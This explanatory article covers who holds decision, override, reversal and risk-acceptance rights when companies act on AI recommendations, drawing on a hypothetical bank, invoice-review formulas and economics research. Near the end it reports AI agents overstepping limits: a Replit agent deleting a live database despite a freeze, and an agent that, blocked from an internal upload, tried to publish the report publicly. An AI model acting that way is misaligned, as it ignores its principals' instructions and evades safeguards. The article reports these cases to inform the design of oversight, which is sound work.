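# Who decides, who can override and who accepts the risk when companies act on AI recommendations

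## What decision rights, overrides and risk acceptance mean

Many companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose or carry out decisions. An AI system may score a loan application, block a suspicious payment or set a price. The company that runs it has to settle who may adopt a proposal, who may replace the proposal, who may undo the result, and who answers for the mistakes that get through. Each of these powers is a decision right, which is the recognised authority to make, approve, change or undo a given kind of decision in an organisation. Decision rights are much older than AI. Banks, for example, have long had rules about how large a loan each manager can approve. An AI system can make thousands of decisions a day, but it cannot hold office or answer for any of them, so the rights stay with people, usually several.

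Lending, a common use of AI, shows this well. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, 54% of the financial firms surveyed were at least piloting AI for modelling credit risk.

### One loan and six decisions

A hypothetical bank lends to small firms. Its AI system reads an applicant's accounts and payment history, estimates the probability that the firm will default, and recommends granting or refusing the loan.

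Somebody first has to set the rule that turns an estimate into a recommendation. Suppose the bank earns £3,000 on a typical loan that is repaid and loses £27,000 on one that goes bad. If the probability of default is *p*, lending pays on average when (1 − *p*) × 3,000 exceeds *p* × 27,000, or when *p* is below 10%. The bank's credit committee sets the cut-off at 8% because the board wants a margin against a recession. That margin reflects part of the board's risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it is willing to let the organisation take. A data scientist can estimate *p*, but the choice of 8% depends on what the bank is prepared to lose and how much it minds turning away firms that would have repaid.

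The head of small-business lending decides separately whether to deploy the system, and could hold back the launch even after the rule is settled. A trial on past applications reveals a flaw in the system, which sharply raises a firm's estimated probability of default if there is any gap in its trading, whatever the reason. The head of lending goes ahead anyway, on the understanding that loan officers will look out for such cases.

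In March a bakery applies for a £40,000 loan to open a second shop. Its takings had fallen to nothing the year before, when roadworks closed its street for three months. The system estimates a 12% probability of default and recommends refusal. A loan officer is the reviewer, the person the bank assigns to check the system's output. She sees that the estimate is well above the cut-off and approves the recommendation, and the refusal letter goes out under her name.

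The same morning, the system recommends lending to a joinery. The officer knows that the joinery's main customer has just become insolvent, so she refuses the loan. This is an override, which means that a person replaces the AI's proposed or chosen decision with a different one. Loan officers at this bank may refuse a loan that the system recommends, but it takes a regional credit manager to grant one that the system recommends refusing, because avoiding bad loans matters more to the bank than keeping customers. The officer who signed the bakery's refusal therefore could not have granted the loan herself, though she could have referred it to the manager.

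Reversal means undoing an action, or making good its effects, after someone has carried it out. When the baker complains, a complaints handler reads the file, reruns the score without the three closed months, gets 5%, and offers the loan. By then another tenant has taken the second shop, so the handler adds a payment for the baker's wasted costs. Making good the effects matters in lending because a late loan is often no use to the borrower.

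The bank also foresaw some errors and chose to accept them. In the trial, the system recommended refusing about 40 sound firms in every 1,000 applicants because of a gap in trading that was already over. The bank expected its officers to catch half of these. The other 20 are residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Before the launch, the chief risk officer signed a statement that the bank would operate with that risk for a year. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision like this one, made by someone with the authority to make it, to operate with a stated residual risk. In most such schemes, a larger risk needs a more senior signature. The risk owner is the named person accountable for managing a particular risk. Here that is the head of small-business lending, not the chief risk officer who signed, and the head of lending has to count the wrongful refusals and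 reduce them.

Fixing the flaw would not eliminate the errors. If the estimates are accurate, 88 of every 100 firms that score 12% would repay, but the bank refuses all 100. Any cut-off produces errors like these, so the committee that sets the rule and the officer who accepts the risk need to look at the same figures. The firms that the bank turns away bear much of the harm, though nobody asked them to accept that risk.

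| Decision | Who holds it at this bank | What the holder cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Credit committee | The outcome of a single application |
| Deploying the system | Head of small-business lending | The cut-off |
| Approving a recommendation | Loan officer | The cut-off, or the way the system treats gaps in trading |
| Overriding a recommendation | Loan officer (loan to refusal); regional credit manager (refusal to loan) | The recommendation that the next similar firm gets |
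| Reversing a decision | Complaints handler | The rule behind the refusal |
| Accepting the remaining errors | Chief risk officer | The harm to a firm that the bank has already refused |

A small lender might give most of these rights to one person. Larger companies do split them, as *Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026) shows from 30 interviews with executives at nine companies. The briefing, from MIT CISR, a research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, divides a decision into framing it, acting on it and learning from the outcome, and different people can be responsible for each part. Its main example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in operation in early 2026. One NZ's leaders set the tolerance for risk, including a rule that the company must never get a customer's price wrong. Every agent has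 a named business owner. The chief financial officer owned an agent that reconciles accounts, while a finance manager inside the AI team managed it day to day. One NZ approved the material about itself, and the briefing doesn't compare it with companies that divide these rights differently, so the example is better evidence that such a division can work than that it leads to better decisions.

MIT CISR also sorts decisions by risk and by ambiguity, meaning how unclear the data leave the answer. Small loans would probably count as high in risk and low in ambiguity. For such decisions, MIT CISR suggests automation within guardrails, with people handling the exceptions. The bakery's application is a problem for this scheme because lending as a class looked unambiguous, and only somebody who knew about the roadworks could see that this application was ambiguous.

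### In the loop and on the loop

The bakery's refusal began as a recommendation, an AI output that proposes a decision and takes effect only if a person adopts it. An automated action is an AI output that takes effect without a person adopting it first. The same software can produce either. Suppose the bank changes its process so that refusal letters go out after 24 hours unless an officer objects. Her screen may look the same, but the refusals are now automated actions because they happen even if she does nothing. A quick test is whether the application would still be refused if the officer were off sick.

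The US National Academies make the same distinction between management by consent, where the system notifies an operator and waits for approval, and management by exception, where the system starts to carry out its decision and the operator can override it. The more common terms are "human in the loop", where a person must act before anything takes effect, and "human on the loop", where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The Australian government's *Key terms* for agentic AI follows this usage and adds "human out of the loop" for systems that decide with no human interaction. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until an authorised person permits it. One process can have a person in the loop at a single gate and on the loop everywhere else.

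Many people use "human in the loop" more loosely. In Stanford HAI's *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, it covers any AI system whose operation includes human feedback or intervention, and correcting errors is enough to qualify. By that definition, the bank with the 24-hour letters still has a human in the loop. Some of the confusion comes from the phrase's history. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the person must prevent harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential acts; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model. A company that reports having a human in the loop therefore tells readers little unless it also says what that person can do and by when.

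Some people with a lot of power over an AI system are outside the loop. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes staff who define what a system is for, set its limits and the acceptable level of risk, audit its results and can suspend it, without reviewing individual cases. At the invented bank, the credit committee and the chief risk officer do most of this work.

### Blame without power

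The baker's complaint names the loan officer because her name is on the letter. But she did not choose the cut-off or build the flaw into the score, and she had no power to grant the loan. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. That blame protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

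Elish's best-documented case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that the automatic controls had started, and within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they misjudged the level. The clogged pipe at the start of the accident had been giving trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Elish says plainly that the operators' actions made things worse, but she objects to accounts that blame only them and leave out the designers, managers and regulators who set the conditions they worked in.

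The loan officer is in a similar position. She could have asked about the three empty months, so it is fair to hold her responsible for not asking, but how fair depends on whether the bank had told her about the flaw and given her time to look. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, actual control over the decision, and a reviewer can easily have the first without much of the second. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, an opinion piece, describes a bank manager with a broader role. Regulators hold her responsible for a lending model's decisions, but she also questions the model, flags suspect outputs and is responsible for correcting them. Her job and the loan officer's could both be called "human in the loop".

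So many people can also contribute to an outcome that no one seems accountable for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, and an essay on AIhub discusses it alongside Elish's idea. At the bank, the committee can blame the score, the data scientists can blame the cut-off, and the head of lending can blame the officers who should have caught the error. The solution to both problems is to make each person answerable for what their decision right allowed them to change. The officer then answers for not asking, the head of lending for launching with a known flaw and a weak safeguard, and the chief risk officer for judging 20 wrongful refusals in 1,000 tolerable.

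Companies, suppliers and regulators disagree about which organisation should be responsible. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 38% of regulators placed primary responsibility on the regulated financial institution, compared with 18% of financial firms and 16% of AI vendors. Firms and vendors most often preferred to decide responsibility case by case, which in practice means after something has gone wrong.

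### Why AI agents make the division harder

All of this is easier when a system produces one output and there is one moment to check it. AI agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement, don't provide that single moment. An agent handling the bakery's application might fetch the accounts, query a credit register, compute the score, write the letter and send it. Some of the early steps settle the outcome. The bakery's three-month closure makes up a quarter of the record if the agent fetches twelve months of accounts, but only a twelfth if it fetches thirty-six. An officer who approves only the final letter may never learn that the agent chose how many months to fetch.

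Requiring human approval at every step is impractical. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who face a stream of requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. The agent also generates intermediate material faster than anyone can review it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats approving each action in a long chain as impossible. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has called reliance on a human in the loop for all agent actions "unlikely to be realistic".

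Companies have so far been fairly cautious. In October, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The full survey, which 105 firms completed, covered agents in detail. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of these firms used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. Even within a year, no more than 9% expected to let agents do things like approve outcomes for customers, so a bank that left the bakery's loan to an agent would still be unusual.

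The 46% deserve more attention than the 2%. When an agent acts within predefined rules, no person is involved in each action, so safety depends on the people who wrote the rules and those who monitor the results. Although 94% of the firms had a firm-wide AI policy or standard, only around half reported ongoing monitoring. The survey covers only firms that chose to answer, and the regulators do not present it as representative of the whole sector.

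The limits on agents are also likely to loosen. In late 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025), which drew on 306 survey responses and 20 in-depth interviews, found that 68% of agents in production ran for at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) links that figure to the unreliability of the models of the time, which have since improved a good deal. The Singapore document recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents prove reliable. Removing a requirement changes the rule for every later case and adds to the errors that the company must accept, so the right to remove it belongs with the credit committee and the chief risk officer. If they never revisit the requirement, tired reviewers will in effect remove it by approving whatever arrives.

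## How authority is divided between people and AI

Economists studied who should propose a decision and who should approve it long before companies had AI systems that could propose one. Most of the ideas come from three papers published in the 1980s and 1990s, and a fourth, from 2020, applies them to AI.

### Proposing and ratifying

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps. Initiation is making proposals, ratification is choosing which ones go ahead, implementation is carrying out the chosen ones, and monitoring is measuring how well the people involved performed and rewarding them accordingly. The same people usually initiate and implement, so Fama and Jensen group those two steps as decision management. They group ratification and monitoring as decision control.

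Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations separate management from control whenever the people who manage decisions bear little of the financial result. A salaried loan officer who could approve her own proposals might lend to her friends at the shareholders' expense. For the same reason, auditors recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments. Fama and Jensen find this separation in large corporations, big professional partnerships, mutual insurers and nonprofits, all of which have a board of some kind that ratifies and monitors what the top managers do. The survival of these organisations suggests that the separation probably helps, but the paper doesn't compare them with similar organisations that lacked it.

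Small firms where one or two people hold all the relevant knowledge are an exception. Separating the steps there would cost more than it saved, and the owner bears the losses from her own mistakes. A shopkeeper who sets prices with an AI tool, for example, doesn't need a second person to ratify them.

An AI system bears none of the gain or loss from its proposals, so by this reasoning it can initiate and implement decisions, but somebody else should ratify and monitor them. When an action is automated, a person ratifies the rule beforehand but nobody ratifies the individual case, so monitoring has to catch any bad decisions in individual cases. The theory fits AI imperfectly because Fama and Jensen were worried about self-interest, which a lending model doesn't have. Its errors arise because it lacks information or because the target its developers gave it differs from what the bank wants,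 and catching them takes knowledge more than independence.

### Where the knowledge is

Separating the steps does not determine who should ratify a decision. Jensen and Meckling (1992), in *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure*, argue that a decision right works best when held by someone with the knowledge the decision needs. General knowledge, such as a price or a quantity, is easy to pass on. Specific knowledge, such as the quirks of one machine or the habits of one customer, is hard to pass on. A company can either pass the knowledge to the person who holds the decision right or give the right to someone who already has the knowledge.

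Jensen and Meckling point out that people learn only afterwards which fact was critical. One sentence would have been enough to report the roadworks outside the bakery in the earlier example. But to be sure of sending it in advance, somebody would have had to send every local fact of that kind, most of which would never matter. The bank could add a box for roadworks to its application form, but not one for every reason a shop might close for three months.

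Moving the decision right towards the local knowledge also has a cost, because local people have their own aims. Jensen and Meckling therefore add two costs together: the cost of deciding with poor information, which usually falls at first as the right moves down the hierarchy, and the cost of inconsistent objectives, which rises. The best place for the right is the level where moving it one more step down would raise the second cost by as much as it lowered the first. Even there, the company makes some bad decisions because of poor information and others because of conflicting aims. The hypothetical bank let loan officers refuse a loan that the system recommended, but not grant one that it recommended refusing. By this reasoning, the restriction makes sense only if officers' motives for lending too freely, such as a bonus for volume, would cost the bank more than it loses by not using their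 local knowledge.

Better information technology can shift authority towards headquarters or towards local managers. Jensen and Meckling describe how computers let the headquarters of Mrs. Fields' Cookies see what each store was doing and send it instructions hour by hour. J.C. Penney, a department store chain, instead used satellite television to show goods to its local managers, who could choose their own stock. AI could also shift authority in either direction. A language model that reads thousands of branch notes gives headquarters local knowledge, while a system that gives every loan officer the bank's best estimate of default risk is a reason to let officers decide more.

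### Formal and real authority

The officer who approved the bakery's refusal had the right to look into the case and refer it upwards, but she didn't know there was anything to look into. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) explains how someone in her position can have formal authority (the right to decide) without real authority (effective control over the decision).

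In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose among projects that look alike at first. Some would be disastrous. By putting in effort, the principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent does so with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her favourite, worth *B* to her. If only the agent is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how well their interests match. She accepts, because α*B* is better than nothing and a blind choice of her own might be one of the disasters. Leaving aside the cost of her effort, she can expect

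*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

The first term covers the cases where she has real authority. The second covers the cases where she could overrule the agent but has no reason to, so he has real authority. If *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, she controls 10% of decisions and he controls 81%. In the other 9%, neither knows anything and nothing goes ahead.

When a reviewer acts on an AI system's recommendations, the reviewer is the principal and the system is the agent. A loan officer who receives 60 recommendations a day and has time to investigate six will adopt the other 54, because she has no grounds for thinking that her own guess would be better. Her name is on all 60 decisions, but for those 54 the real authority lies with the system, and so with the people who built it and set its cut-off.

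Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency both have this effect. The sooner a decision loses its value, the less carefully the principal checks it, and she skips the check if her interests and the subordinate's match closely enough. They also find a benefit in overload. A principal with too many subordinates can't interfere much, so the subordinates have more reason to find good projects. That benefit doesn't carry over to AI, because an AI system's output doesn't get worse when people keep overruling it. A company that overloads its reviewers therefore loses control without getting more initiative from the AI.

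A reviewer can also lose real authority before any recommendation reaches her. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI, places real authority with whoever controls the options and how the trade-offs are presented. For example, an officer who chooses freely among three repayment plans has not considered a fourth that the system left out.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for more checks, and actually override the decision or escalate it. The framework is for research teams, but the loan officer would also fail this test, because she couldn't grant the loan and had no time to ask questions. Giving her an explanation or a confidence score wouldn't be enough by itself, since neither has reliably improved how well people and AI perform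 together.

Aghion and Tirole also describe a middle course, which they call contingent delegation. The agent acts without prior approval, and the principal can stop or undo the action later at some cost. The principal will step in only when the mistake costs more than the reversal. If undoing a payment costs €300 in staff time and fees, the company will leave a €200 mistake uncorrected, and it should expect many such mistakes.

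### Giving the final say to an AI

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, turn this into a choice that companies now face. The principal is the company, and it gives the final say either to an employee or to an AI. The AI finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, at no cost, and favours the one that is best for the company, worth *B*. The employee finds out with probability *e*, which takes effort, and favours a project that is worth *b* to the employee and α*B* to the company. The company's favourite gives the employee only β*b*, where β is also at most 1. Whoever has the final say picks their own favourite if they know it, and otherwise takes the other's suggestion. The company can expect:

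- *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* if the AI decides
- *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB* if the employee decides

The employee chooses how hard to work after learning who has the final say. If the AI decides, the employee's knowledge matters only when the AI has found nothing, so extra effort is worth (1 − *E*)*b*. If the employee decides, their knowledge always matters, but it sometimes replaces an AI suggestion that would have been worth β*b* anyway, so extra effort is worth (1 − β*E*)*b*. The second amount is never smaller, so people work at least as hard when they have the final say. Both amounts shrink as *E* grows, so a better AI reduces the person's effort whoever decides. Athey and colleagues call this the temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

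This can leave the company worse off. For example, suppose *B* and *b* equal 1, α and β equal 0.8, and effort *e* reduces the employee's payoff by *e*²/2. The employee's effort is then 1 − *E* when the AI decides and 1 − 0.8*E* when the employee decides.

| How often the AI finds the answer | Effort if the AI decides | Company's value if the AI decides | Effort if the employee decides | Company's value if the employee decides |
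|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.87 |

In this example, an AI that finds the answer 40% of the time leaves the company worse off, because the employee's effort falls by more than the AI contributes. When the AI decides, it has to succeed 75% of the time before the company does as well as it did without the AI. The example overstates the danger, since this employee would find the answer every time without help. Athey and colleagues prove that the company always gains from a better AI if the employee's interests are far enough from the company's, or if effort doesn't respond too strongly to the AI's quality. The company would let a perfect AI make the decision.

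The AI should have the final say in every row where it finds anything, even though the employee works harder when the AI doesn't have the final say. That changes if the employee's favourite option is worth 0.95 to the company and the company's favourite is worth only 0.5 to the employee. With an AI that succeeds 40% of the time, the company then gets 0.84 if the employee decides and 0.74 if the AI does. The case for leaving the decision with a person is therefore strongest when the company can trust the person's choice and the person badly wants to make it.

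Athey and colleagues distinguish four types of AI. A replacement AI is good enough to decide by itself. An augmentation AI advises a person who keeps the final say, and the company always benefits from improving it. An unreliable AI has the final say, but the company deliberately keeps it worse than it could be so that the employee stays alert. An antagonistic AI makes suggestions the employee dislikes enough to work harder to avoid them. The last two types follow from their model but are hard to recommend. A bank that kept its lending AI weak to keep its staff alert would disadvantage its loan applicants, whom the model doesn't include.

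The basic model is also unlike most reviewing because its AI either finds the right answer or reports nothing, whereas a real system nearly always recommends something and is sometimes wrong. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) model an AI that is wrong with probability *p* and a reviewer who catches some of the errors by making an effort. If the company pays the reviewer for accurate results, careful checking can raise the chance of payment by at most *p*. If the error rate falls from 2% to 0.2%, the bonus therefore has to be about ten times larger to motivate the same care. Yin and colleagues prove that every payment scheme based only on accuracy eventually becomes unaffordable as errors become rarer. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of related work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, adds that a rational company might respond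 by accepting occasional failures or choosing a less reliable system.

A better solution is for the company to plant some recommendations it knows are wrong and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. The reward for care then depends on how many errors the company plants rather than how often the AI fails. Past mistakes that people have already corrected make good test cases because they look like real ones. The reviewer must not be able to tell which cases are planted, and the company must ensure that no planted recommendation takes effect if she misses the error.

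An experiment partly supports the prediction about effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 CVs each, with AI help of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each CV and judged less accurately. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, reports that recruiters were 74.4% accurate with an AI that was right 85% of the time and 75.4% accurate with one that was right 75% of the time. He doubts that this small gap would replicate, but is more optimistic about the finding on time and effort. He also notes that the better AI's unaltered answers would have been more accurate than the judgements of any group of recruiters. People may well put in less effort when the AI is good, but the experiment is weak evidence for buying a worse one.

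### When review pays

A company can't review every recommendation carefully, so it needs a way to tell which ones are worth checking. Suppose a manufacturer's AI system recommends paying suppliers' invoices. Let *p* now be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, for instance because the invoice is a duplicate, and let *L* be the loss that correcting the error avoids.

Without review, the company expects to lose *pL* on each invoice. A reviewer corrects a wrong recommendation with probability *d*, which brings that loss down to *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. But each review costs *c*. The reviewer also rejects some correct recommendations, with probability *f*, and each of these mistakes costs *G* in late fees and annoyed suppliers. Only the correct recommendations, a share of 1 − *p*, are open to that mistake. The total with review is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fG*. Review pays when this is less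 than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *G*.

The left side is what the reviewer saves and the right side is what she costs. Suppose 2% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer corrects 60% of those. Each review costs €12, and she wrongly rejects 3% of correct recommendations at €200 each. In 1,000 invoices there are 20 errors, of which she corrects 12. The reviews cost €12,000 and about 29 wrongful rejections cost €5,880, for a total of €17,880. She saves €60,000 if each error would have cost €5,000, but only €6,000 if each would have cost €500, in which case the company loses money by employing her. Review breaks even when an error costs about €1,490.

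This reviewer makes the company's decisions less accurate, since she corrects 12 wrong ones and overturns 29 right ones. At €5,000 she is still worth paying for, because a bad payment does 25 times as much damage as a delayed good one, but a company that judged her by accuracy alone would get rid of her.

Her own errors strongly affect the result. The standard model in the field, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces to work from 1977, recommends review whenever the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. If she were perfect, as that model assumes, the break-even loss would be only €600. Letting her miss 40% of errors raises it to €1,000, and her wrongful rejections account for the rest of the increase. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule that allows for errors left after review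 but gives every error the same cost. The two rules are the same if *G* equals *L*.

A company can't infer *d* and *f* from a person's record at the job itself, because a good decision-maker may not be a good reviewer. *Who Should Verify?* (2026) reports two language models that each answered 803 of the same 1,000 questions correctly. When they reviewed a third model's answers, one finished with 51 more correct than the other. Those reviewers were AI systems, but there is no obvious reason why people would vary less. A company can measure *d* directly by planting errors among the cases under review, and *f* by including cases known to be correct.

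Review adds wages and delays other work, because the other invoices wait while the reviewer checks one. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that a busy reviewer should require a higher risk of error before she checks an output. *The Checking Problem* (2026) compares the cost of checking an output with the cost of producing it. An invoice total is quick to check, so a tool that reads totals can save money even if someone reviews every output. But checking a judgment about whether a contract is a good deal takes nearly as long as making that judgment.

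*The Checking Problem* also advises buyers to ask whether a system can flag its likely errors. This is good advice because flagging can change which invoices are worth reviewing. Suppose the system flags 10% of invoices as doubtful, and these contain three-quarters of all errors. The error rate is then 15% among flagged invoices and about 0.6% among the rest. If the reviewer is equally good at catching errors in both groups, review breaks even at €190 for flagged invoices and about €5,400 for the others. The manufacturer should now review a flagged €500 invoice and let an unflagged €5,000 one through, which reverses both of the earlier answers.

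A better AI reduces the value of human review in two ways. It leaves fewer errors to catch, so if each error costs €5,000, review costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.6%, even if the reviewer stays as sharp as before. The reviewer will probably also become less effective, because inspectors miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes. The paper also warns against looking only at the error rate. If AI triples the number of applications to a review agency and better screening halves the agency's error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful applications.

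### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers only the expected losses that somebody has included in *L* and *G*. For an invoice, the company bears nearly all of the losses. In the bakery case, the bank lost a typical profit of £3,000 through a wrongful refusal, but the baker lost a second shop. A bank that counts only its own loss will review too few refusals. Some people also have a right to have a person consider their case, and a company can't deny them that right to save €12 of a clerk's time, whatever result the formula gives.

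The formula also treats each decision as a separate gamble, but errors often occur in batches. If a software update makes the manufacturer's system miss every duplicate from its largest supplier, hundreds of bad payments may go out in a week. The average error rate over several years could still be 2%, while the loss in that one week might be more than the company can afford. A reviewer who relies on the same data as the system is likely to miss the same errors, so *d* may be lowest when it matters most. But catching the first error in such a batch lets the company stop the others, which is worth far more than the *L* of a single invoice. This is a good reason to review a random sample of cases even where the formula does not justify it.

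Accountability is missing too. However accurate the AI is, a company may want a named person to consider every dismissal, because the employee is owed an explanation from someone who could have decided differently. That is a fair reason for review only if the reviewer can actually decide differently. If *d* is close to zero, the reviewer's signature protects no one and only determines who is blamed.

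### The AI Decision Matrix

Companies rarely have good figures for all of these quantities, and many sort their decisions into broad types instead. MIT CISR's version, the AI Decision Matrix from its June 2026 briefing, sorts decisions by ambiguity and risk. Risk covers both how much damage a wrong decision does and how hard it is to reverse. This gives four types of decision, each with a different division of framing, acting and learning between people and AI.

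| Type | Ambiguity and risk | Framing | Acting | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Both low | People set it in advance | AI | AI, while a process owner watches for patterns |
| Consequential | Low ambiguity, high risk | People set the guardrails and the tolerance for risk | AI, while people monitor and handle exceptions | A risk owner with authority to change the system |
| Exploratory | High ambiguity, low risk | People and AI together, as the work goes on | AI, while people monitor | The people who use the AI |
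| Strategic | Both high | Executive sponsors | People, with support from AI | Executive sponsors |

One NZ, the telecommunications company in the briefing, provides an example of each type of decision. Choosing the audience for a marketing campaign is a routine decision. An agent turns the marketer's request into a database query, which has cut the time this takes by 60%, though marketing teams still check the audience before they launch. Consequential decisions include whether an agent may upgrade a customer's plan. Agents resolve more than 60% of customers' questions in One NZ's app, and the company judged that having a person answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving it. In exploratory work, the AI produces many ideas for campaigns and marketers choose from them. The strategic example is managing power use across the network. Fifteen agents analyse the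 network's data and another recommends what to do, but people decide because they have to weigh reliability and customers' experience against cost.

A decision can change type without anyone intending it. One NZ's marketing teams started by asking AI for ideas and are now developing campaigns that agents run from start to finish. MIT CISR describes this as a move from exploratory to strategic, which, according to its table, should involve an executive sponsor. A company that classifies each use of AI only at launch would miss the change.

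The matrix is easier to use than the formula, and it accounts for ambiguity, which the formula does not. When the answer is ambiguous, reviewers may disagree about whether a recommendation was wrong, so *p* and *d* lose much of their meaning. But the matrix leaves out how good the reviewers are and what their time costs. It also doesn't set the boundary between low and high risk, though for the manufacturer's invoices, the break-even of €1,490 is a defensible starting point.

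The matrix is based on 30 interviews at companies in telecommunications, financial services, manufacturing and law. The interviews are a reasonable basis for describing how large companies think about the problem, but they don't show whether using the matrix improves outcomes. One NZ's two figures measure time saved and questions resolved, not how many of the AI's decisions were right.

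## Approving, stopping and reversing automated actions

Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice example replaces its recommendation system with an AI agent that pays suppliers directly. The company can still step in before a payment, while the agent is working, or after the money has gone. The table lists the main ways to do this in that order.

| When | Control | Who should hold the right | What they need to know | How it can fail |
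|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Permission list | Manager of the process | Every tool and account the agent can reach | The list exists only as an instruction to the agent |
| Before | Spending limit | Finance director | The loss the company can bear in a day | Many small payments add up |
| Before | Approval gate | Someone who could make the decision without AI | The exact action, the evidence for it, and whether the company can undo it | Tired approvers accept everything |
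| Before | Two-person approval | Two people with separate duties | The original evidence, which each checks alone | Each relies on the other |
| During | Alert | A named person on duty | What is abnormal and what to do about it | Nobody reads it |
| During | Automatic limit | Risk team, which operators cannot overrule | Running totals, including actions in progress | Nobody has connected it to the system that acts |
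| During | Stop | Any operator on duty | A credible sign of trouble | It leaves work half done |
| After | Delayed settlement | Payments team | Which payments are still on hold | The hold ends before anyone looks |
| After | Rollback | Technical owner of the system | What the backup contains and what has changed since | It erases good work too |
| After | Compensation | Manager with a budget for it | Who lost out and by how much | People who never complain get nothing |
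| After | Correcting later decisions | Manager of the process | Which decisions relied on the first | Nobody kept a record |

### Permissions, limits and gates

A permission list sets out what the agent may do freely, what it must ask about and what it may never do. The manufacturer's agent might be free to pay existing suppliers, have to ask before adding a new one, and be unable to change a supplier's bank details. The list works only if software enforces it. Writing a rule into an agent's instructions is not enough, as Jason Lemkin discovered in July 2025.

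Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. He was building an app for it with Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs software from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a freeze on all changes and, by SaaStr's account, gave eleven warnings in capital letters. The agent still deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records on executives and about 1,200 company profiles. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and the agent could still write to the database, which Replit's product used for both testing and live data. Replit responded by separating the two and blocking the agent from the live database by default. This limits the agent's permissions, so it doesn't depend on how the agent interprets an instruction, but SaaStr points out that it still doesn't enforce a freeze on code changes.

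A company that limits the size of each payment an agent can make also needs to limit the daily total. An agent that may pay up to €10,000 at a time can send €2.7 million in 300 payments of €9,000. The finance director should set the daily limit, since she knows how much the company could lose in a day and still pay its staff. The total must include payments that have been sent but have not yet arrived.

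An approver should have the authority to make the same decision without the AI. A clerk who isn't allowed to sign a €50,000 payment shouldn't be able to approve one because an AI agent proposed it. The approver needs to see the amount, the bank account and the original invoice rather than the agent's summary of it. If she doesn't respond, the request should lapse, because letting the payment go through would make it an automated action again.

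A person reviewing an agent's request may also want to reject the whole approach, because agents often try another way when one is blocked. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. They recommend that tools distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Anthropic, the AI company that makes that coding agent, describes an agent inside the company that couldn't upload a report to an internal drive. The agent then tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, but an automated check blocked it.

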